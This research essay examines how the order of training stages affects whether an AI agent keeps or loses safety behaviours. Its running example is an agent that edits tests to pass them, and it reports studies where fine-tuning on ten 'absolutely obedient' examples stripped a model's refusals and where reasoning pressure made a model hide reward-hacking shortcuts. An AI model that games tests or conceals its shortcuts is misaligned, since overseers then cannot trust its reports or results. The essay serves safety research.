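Developers of large models have used all of these arrangements. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes four stages: supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, supervised fine-tuning on both reasoning and general data, and reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and harmless while refining its reasoning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo followed a similar recipe. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) also lists general reinforcement learning as the last stage for Qwen3. In these models, much of the training on human preferences came after the model had learned to reason, though DeepSeek-R1's final stage combined it with further training on reasoning.

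DeepSeek mixed its training further in a later model, V3.2. It first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and agentic coding and used them to generate training data for a single model. It then combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one stage of reinforcement learning. The company said it did this because training in several stages often causes catastrophic forgetting.

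In *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia made the opposite choice, largely for practical reasons. It trained models on one area at a time, first human preferences, then strict instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. A computer can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, but running a program takes much longer, so a mixed stage has to wait for the slowest checks. Separate stages also let developers choose the best settings for each area.

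Wang and colleagues tested the models after every stage and reported that later stages rarely lowered earlier scores. The 14-billion-parameter model went through four more stages after the one on preferences, yet it finished 12.6 points higher than before reinforcement learning on ArenaHard, a test of how well responses match human preferences. It also gained 11.5 points on a programming test and 8.6 on software repairs. This fits the evidence that models forget little during on-policy training when the tasks don't reward what earlier training discouraged.

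Three months later, Nvidia changed the order in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). It trained the model to follow strict instructions first and to match human preferences later, because instruction training had lowered preference scores while preference training barely affected instruction-following. Nvidia concludes that no order is best for every model. It looks for the order in which the stages interfere least, and combines areas that don't conflict. One stage, for example, combined science questions, tool use and structured output, and the model improved on tests of all three.

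Even a carefully chosen order did not prevent all forgetting, so the developers added a stage of on-policy distillation in the middle. For each of several areas, they used the best earlier version of the model as a teacher. The current model writes its own responses, and the relevant teacher scores each token by how much more or less likely the teacher was to write it than the current model. This gives far more detailed feedback than one reward for a whole response. After 52 steps, the score on ArenaHard's difficult prompts had risen from 71.5 to 85.5, while ordinary preference training took 160 steps to reach 80.7. A developer could similarly use an early version of the repair agent as a teacher to restore its habit of leaving tests alone, if that early version also leaves them alone on large repairs.

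The order in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* resembles the repair agent's in another way. The initial fine-tuning includes about 4,000 safety examples among more than 20 million, and the preference stage includes some safety data. Training on long documents, difficult programming and software engineering comes afterward. In the final stage, the reward depends on whether the code compiles and passes its tests. The developers chose this order using tests of ability, instruction-following and human preference, so it may not be the best order for preserving a rule against editing tests.

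## Testing whether a safety behavior is kept, suppressed or erased

Suppose the repair agent edits tests in 2% of large repairs before a new stage of training and in 30% after it. The increase doesn't show how much of the earlier learning is left. The agent might return to 2% after training on a few examples, in which case a short refresher after each stage would be enough. Or it might have to relearn the rule from the beginning, in which case the developer would do better to change the training itself.

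### Extinction and savings

A learned response can stop without being erased. If an experimenter repeatedly follows a tone with a mild shock, people start to sweat when they hear the tone. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock, the sweating stops, which psychologists call extinction. But the sweating often returns after a delay, or when they hear the tone in a different room.

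For the repair agent, the extinguished response would be editing tests, which it did in 30% of attempts before safety training stopped it. The human findings suggest testing whether the agent starts editing tests again in settings unlike those used in safety training, such as much larger projects.

What people have learned can also survive after they seem to have lost it. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that lists of nonsense syllables took him about a third less time to relearn a day later than they had taken to learn. For an AI model, savings can be defined in terms of updates to the weights:

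savings = (first updates − relearning updates) / first updates

If the agent first needed 200 updates to get down to 2% and now needs 20, the savings are (200 − 20) / 200, or 90%.

That figure may overstate how much of the rule survived. The agent has since trained on thousands of repairs, and might now learn any rule about files faster. A developer can check this with a second agent that had the same repair training but never received the penalty. If the second agent needs 50 updates to learn the rule, the earlier safety training saved only 30 of those 50 updates, or 60%.

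Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used a control of this kind with invented facts. Some copies of a small Qwen model learned a fact, while others saw the same name and answer without the link between them. Zhou then trained all the copies on about 3,000 other facts, which weakened the earlier learning, and finally on the original fact. Copies that had learned it before improved faster in all three training runs. Copies that had first learned a wrong answer to the same question showed no such advantage, so practice with the question doesn't explain the result.

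Earlier learning modestly reduced the number of updates needed, by about 18% compared with learning a completely new fact. The copies had only partly forgotten the facts, and those that had learned a fact still slightly favored the right answer when relearning began. The reduction remained after Zhou adjusted for this head start.

To count updates, a developer has to choose a target and check progress regularly. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), researchers retrained speech models on a language some had learned earlier. They measured accuracy every 100 steps and interpolated between checks to estimate when each model reached the target. Checks on the repair agent would take more work, because violations are rare. With 400 attempts per check, a measured rate of 5% would still have a standard error of about one percentage point.

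### Refusals that return after a few examples

A safety behavior can disappear and return after training on only a few examples. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, started with Llama 2 7B Chat, which scored 100% on a test of refusing harmful requests. They trained it on ten examples containing an instruction to be an "absolutely obedient agent", and its score fell to 0%. They then trained it on ten refusals that the original model had written, and the score rose to about 99%.

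Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, meaning that a model retains what it learned but stops applying it. This is plausible, but the experiment had no control model without earlier safety training. Such a model might also learn to refuse from ten examples, since a refusal can be little more than an apology. The test also contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. One of the refusals the researchers list was to someone asking how to legally evict a tenant.

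Their experiment with invented biographies is more convincing. A model learned facts about 100,000 people and practiced answering questions about them, then began training on 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers retrained copies on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Copies taken early in the new training recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and those taken at the end recovered to 96%. The copies couldn't have worked out one person's birthday from another's, so they must have kept the facts.

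The same method would not work for a rule, because an agent that had never learned to leave tests alone could learn to do so from one half of the repairs and then apply the rule to the other half. Testing safety behaviors therefore requires the control model.

Later studies also report fast recovery. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ten safety examples undid the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 undid the damage from 5,000. Starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced the attack success rate, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The researchers argue that a fixed phrase contains no safety knowledge, so the models must have retained some. But a refusal naturally follows an apology, perhaps even for a model that never had safety training.

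Zhang, He and colleagues (*Safety at One Shot*, 2026) restored safety in five models with a single example, no matter how many harmful examples they had used to damage it. If one example is always enough, the speed of recovery is weak evidence of how much damage the earlier training did.

All these models lost their refusals through supervised fine-tuning. A habit that reinforcement learning has rewarded may be harder to correct. When Shen introduced a penalty late, the model still broke the API limit in 71% of attempts, but it had never previously learned to respect the limit.

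Developers can also try to prevent the loss. Zheng and colleagues kept the lowest layers of Llama 2 fixed during the harmful training. Harmful requests succeeded 99.8% of the time with no layers fixed, 79.6% with three and 1.2% with six. A developer who fixed layers in the repair agent would also have to check that it could still learn large repairs.

### Fast suppression and slow erosion

Fast recovery may be possible only for a limited time. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar, then on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but it took orders of magnitude more training for them to lose the ability to interpret those rules in their input. That loss began when the models' internal representations of the rules started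 to fade, which Luo and colleagues attribute to noise that accumulates over many updates. After that point, a few examples may no longer be enough to restore a behavior.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also affected the two processes differently. The time until the models stopped using the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representations faded was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first period and quadruple the second, so a developer might preserve more of an old behavior this way, even if the new training took twice as many updates.

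Suppressed knowledge sometimes returns without relearning. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught new facts to OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old facts did not recover.

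Palit and colleagues propose that early training shifts all the model's internal states in a common direction, which favors the new answers and hides the old ones. With random facts, the shift stops being useful once the model has to learn each fact separately, so training reverses it. With real products, the shift remains useful because the kind of product helps predict the manufacturer. Large repairs also have a lot in common, so a rule hidden by training on them might not return by itself.

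Palit and colleagues also restored many of the old facts by removing the direction in which each weight matrix had changed most from the change in that matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. A developer could try this on a copy of the repair agent. Unlike retraining, the edit uses no new safety examples, so it can't teach the agent the rule again. However, Palit and colleagues tested only facts, and the edit also made the model worse at recalling the new facts.

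The result of a test can depend heavily on its timing, and testing only at the end of each stage can miss both the damage and the recovery. Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama model on eight tasks in turn. Its score on financial questions fell from 37% to 0% after it trained on science questions, then rose to 62% after the next task. In Zhou's experiment, the low point appeared to be at 250 updates when tests were widely spaced, but more frequent testing showed a much deeper low near 100.

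### Testing with the penalty removed

Performance during training can also make a behavior look more secure than it is. In a 1984 review, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis. It holds that frequent feedback guides people toward the right movement, but that they may come to rely on it and perform worse when it stops.

Winstein and Schmidt tested how the frequency of feedback affects learning in 1990 by teaching people a pattern of arm movements with a lever. One group received feedback after every attempt, and the other after half of them, mostly early in practice. The groups did about equally well in practice, but the group with less feedback did better the next day on a test without feedback. Later results have been mixed. For example, Wulf, Shea and Matschiner found in 1998 that frequent feedback helped people learn a more complex movement on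 a ski simulator.

A developer can take the same precaution and test the repair agent without the penalty. A test with fixed weights already has no penalty, because the agent receives no training reward, but it may still contain signs of one, such as a warning that someone is checking the files or a lock that blocks any edit. The developer should remove these signs in a secure copy of the project and see what the agent does. In the landing experiment by Turchetta and colleagues, the learners that crashed least under a safeguard crashed most often once the safeguard was removed.

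Another test is to continue training a copy of the agent on task reward alone and record how quickly violations increase. Violations may rise much faster in one agent than in another, even if both start with a 2% violation rate. A comparison agent that never had the penalty would show how quickly violations develop without earlier safety training.

### Violations that become harder to see

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that violations have become rarer when they have only become less visible. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the reward put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

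During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate. This supports Google's view that the pressure on the model's reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

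As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer who read only the reasoning, but the number it took silently would have risen from 11 to 46.

The developer should therefore compare the test files and settings before and after each of the repair agent's attempts, and count every forbidden change, whether or not the agent mentions it. The agent's reasoning can still help explain why a violation happened, but if the agent reports fewer violations, that is not evidence that it is following the rule.

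### An experiment on order and reward

To find out how much the order of training matters, a developer would need to vary it separately from the reward for breaking the rule. Suppose every agent trains on the same 5,000 small repairs and 5,000 large ones, with a penalty for editing tests only in the small repairs. The agents differ in the order of the repairs:

- **Blocked:** all the small repairs come before the first large one.
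- **Gradual:** training starts with small repairs, and the share of large ones rises steadily until no small ones are left.
- **Interleaved:** small and large repairs appear in random order throughout.

Half the agents in each group have a high reward gap on large repairs, because their reward depends on test files that they can edit. For the other half, a protected copy of the tests determines the reward, so editing the visible copy doesn't raise it. This makes six groups with the same tasks and the same amount of safety training. The developer should check that the groups use similar amounts of compute, since some agents may learn to make longer attempts. Two more groups, one for each reward gap, would train without a penalty and serve as controls for measuring savings.

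Each agent would then attempt small repairs, large repairs and a new kind of large repair, perhaps in an unfamiliar programming language or with unfamiliar tools. None of the specific repairs would have appeared in its training. The new kind needs a separate test because retention doesn't guarantee transfer. In Thürer and colleagues' experiment with the robotic handle, the random group retained more of its practice performance than the blocked groups, but it did no better with the untrained hand.

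Shea and Morgan tested people in both orders so that the test wouldn't favor one group. In the agent experiment, the groups could differ simply because of what they trained on last, since the blocked and gradual groups finish with large repairs and the interleaved group finishes with a mixture. To check this, the developer could test a copy of every agent, train it on the same short mixed block, and test it again. If the differences between the groups disappear, the most recent training probably caused them.

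Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Shen varied how many tasks rewarded violations, but not the order of the tasks. Fernando and colleagues compared separate and mixed training, but neither of their objectives rewarded breaking a rule. A study that trained agents on increasingly hard levels of Doom did not report retests on the easy ones.

### What each explanation predicts

The blocked group should also take all three tests after its last small repair, to show whether the rule extended to large repairs in the first place. The table shows what each explanation predicts for this group.

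| Explanation | Before training on large repairs | Afterwards, low reward gap | Afterwards, high reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule never extended | Violations common in large repairs only | Much the same | Even more common in large repairs |
| Reward outbid the penalty | Rare in both sizes | Rare in both sizes | Common in large repairs, and possibly in small ones |
| Later training overwrote the rule | Rare in both sizes | Common in both sizes | Common in both sizes |

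Training order should matter most if training on large repairs overwrites the behavior, because the interleaved group keeps practicing small repairs with the penalty, which should correct any accidental damage. If the problem is that large repairs reward editing tests, interleaving may only teach the agent to distinguish the two sizes and edit tests only in large repairs. If the rule never extended to large repairs, interleaving may not help either, because large repairs carry no penalty.

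Testing the agent on the new kind of large repair helps show what it learned from the high reward gap. If it edits tests there too, it has probably learned a general habit of pursuing the score. If it doesn't, it may have learned only that editing tests earns more reward in the projects it trained on.

Once violations have become common in small repairs, the developer can retrain copies of the agents with the penalty to see whether the rule was suppressed or erased. If they learn the rule much faster than the control group does, that suggests it was suppressed. The developer should retrain every agent on the same honest examples, not on its own attempts, because agents that rarely behaved honestly would have fewer good attempts to learn from and would seem to have forgotten more.

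The explanations can also combine. If the rule extends only partly to large repairs, the agent will edit some tests from the start, and a high reward gap will reinforce those attempts. The violation rate would then be moderate before training on large repairs and much higher afterwards.

### How many attempts and training runs

Low violation rates are hard to compare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

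n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 2% and 6%, this is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) / 0.0016, or about 370 attempts per group. On average, one group would commit about 7 violations and the other about 22. With 50 attempts each, the expected numbers would be 1 and 3, and chance could easily reverse their order.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at the same repair are correlated because some repairs tempt the agent more than others. If that correlation is 0.2, making ten attempts at each of 37 repairs provides only as much information as about 130 independent attempts. It is therefore better to test the agent once on each of 370 repairs. Testing whether the effect of order depends on the reward gap would take about twice as many attempts per group, because that comparison involves four uncertain rates instead of two.

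More attempts can't make up for too few training runs, because two agents trained the same way can behave differently if they started with different random numbers or were given the tasks in a different order. In Speckmann and Eimer's grid-world experiment, for example, forgetting slowed with repetition in only some runs. Zhou found that models with the same history but different random seeds could differ by more than the margin he had set for treating two models as equivalent.

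Suppose the true violation rates of agents trained in the same way have a standard deviation of three percentage points. Detecting a four-point difference between two orders would then take about nine training runs per group, even if the developer could measure every agent's rate perfectly. With six main groups and two controls, that is 72 runs. A developer who can't do that many could begin with the blocked and interleaved orders at both reward gaps, which would take 36 runs without the controls. The developer could then test whether order matters and whether its effect depends on the reward, but not whether a lost rule had left any savings.
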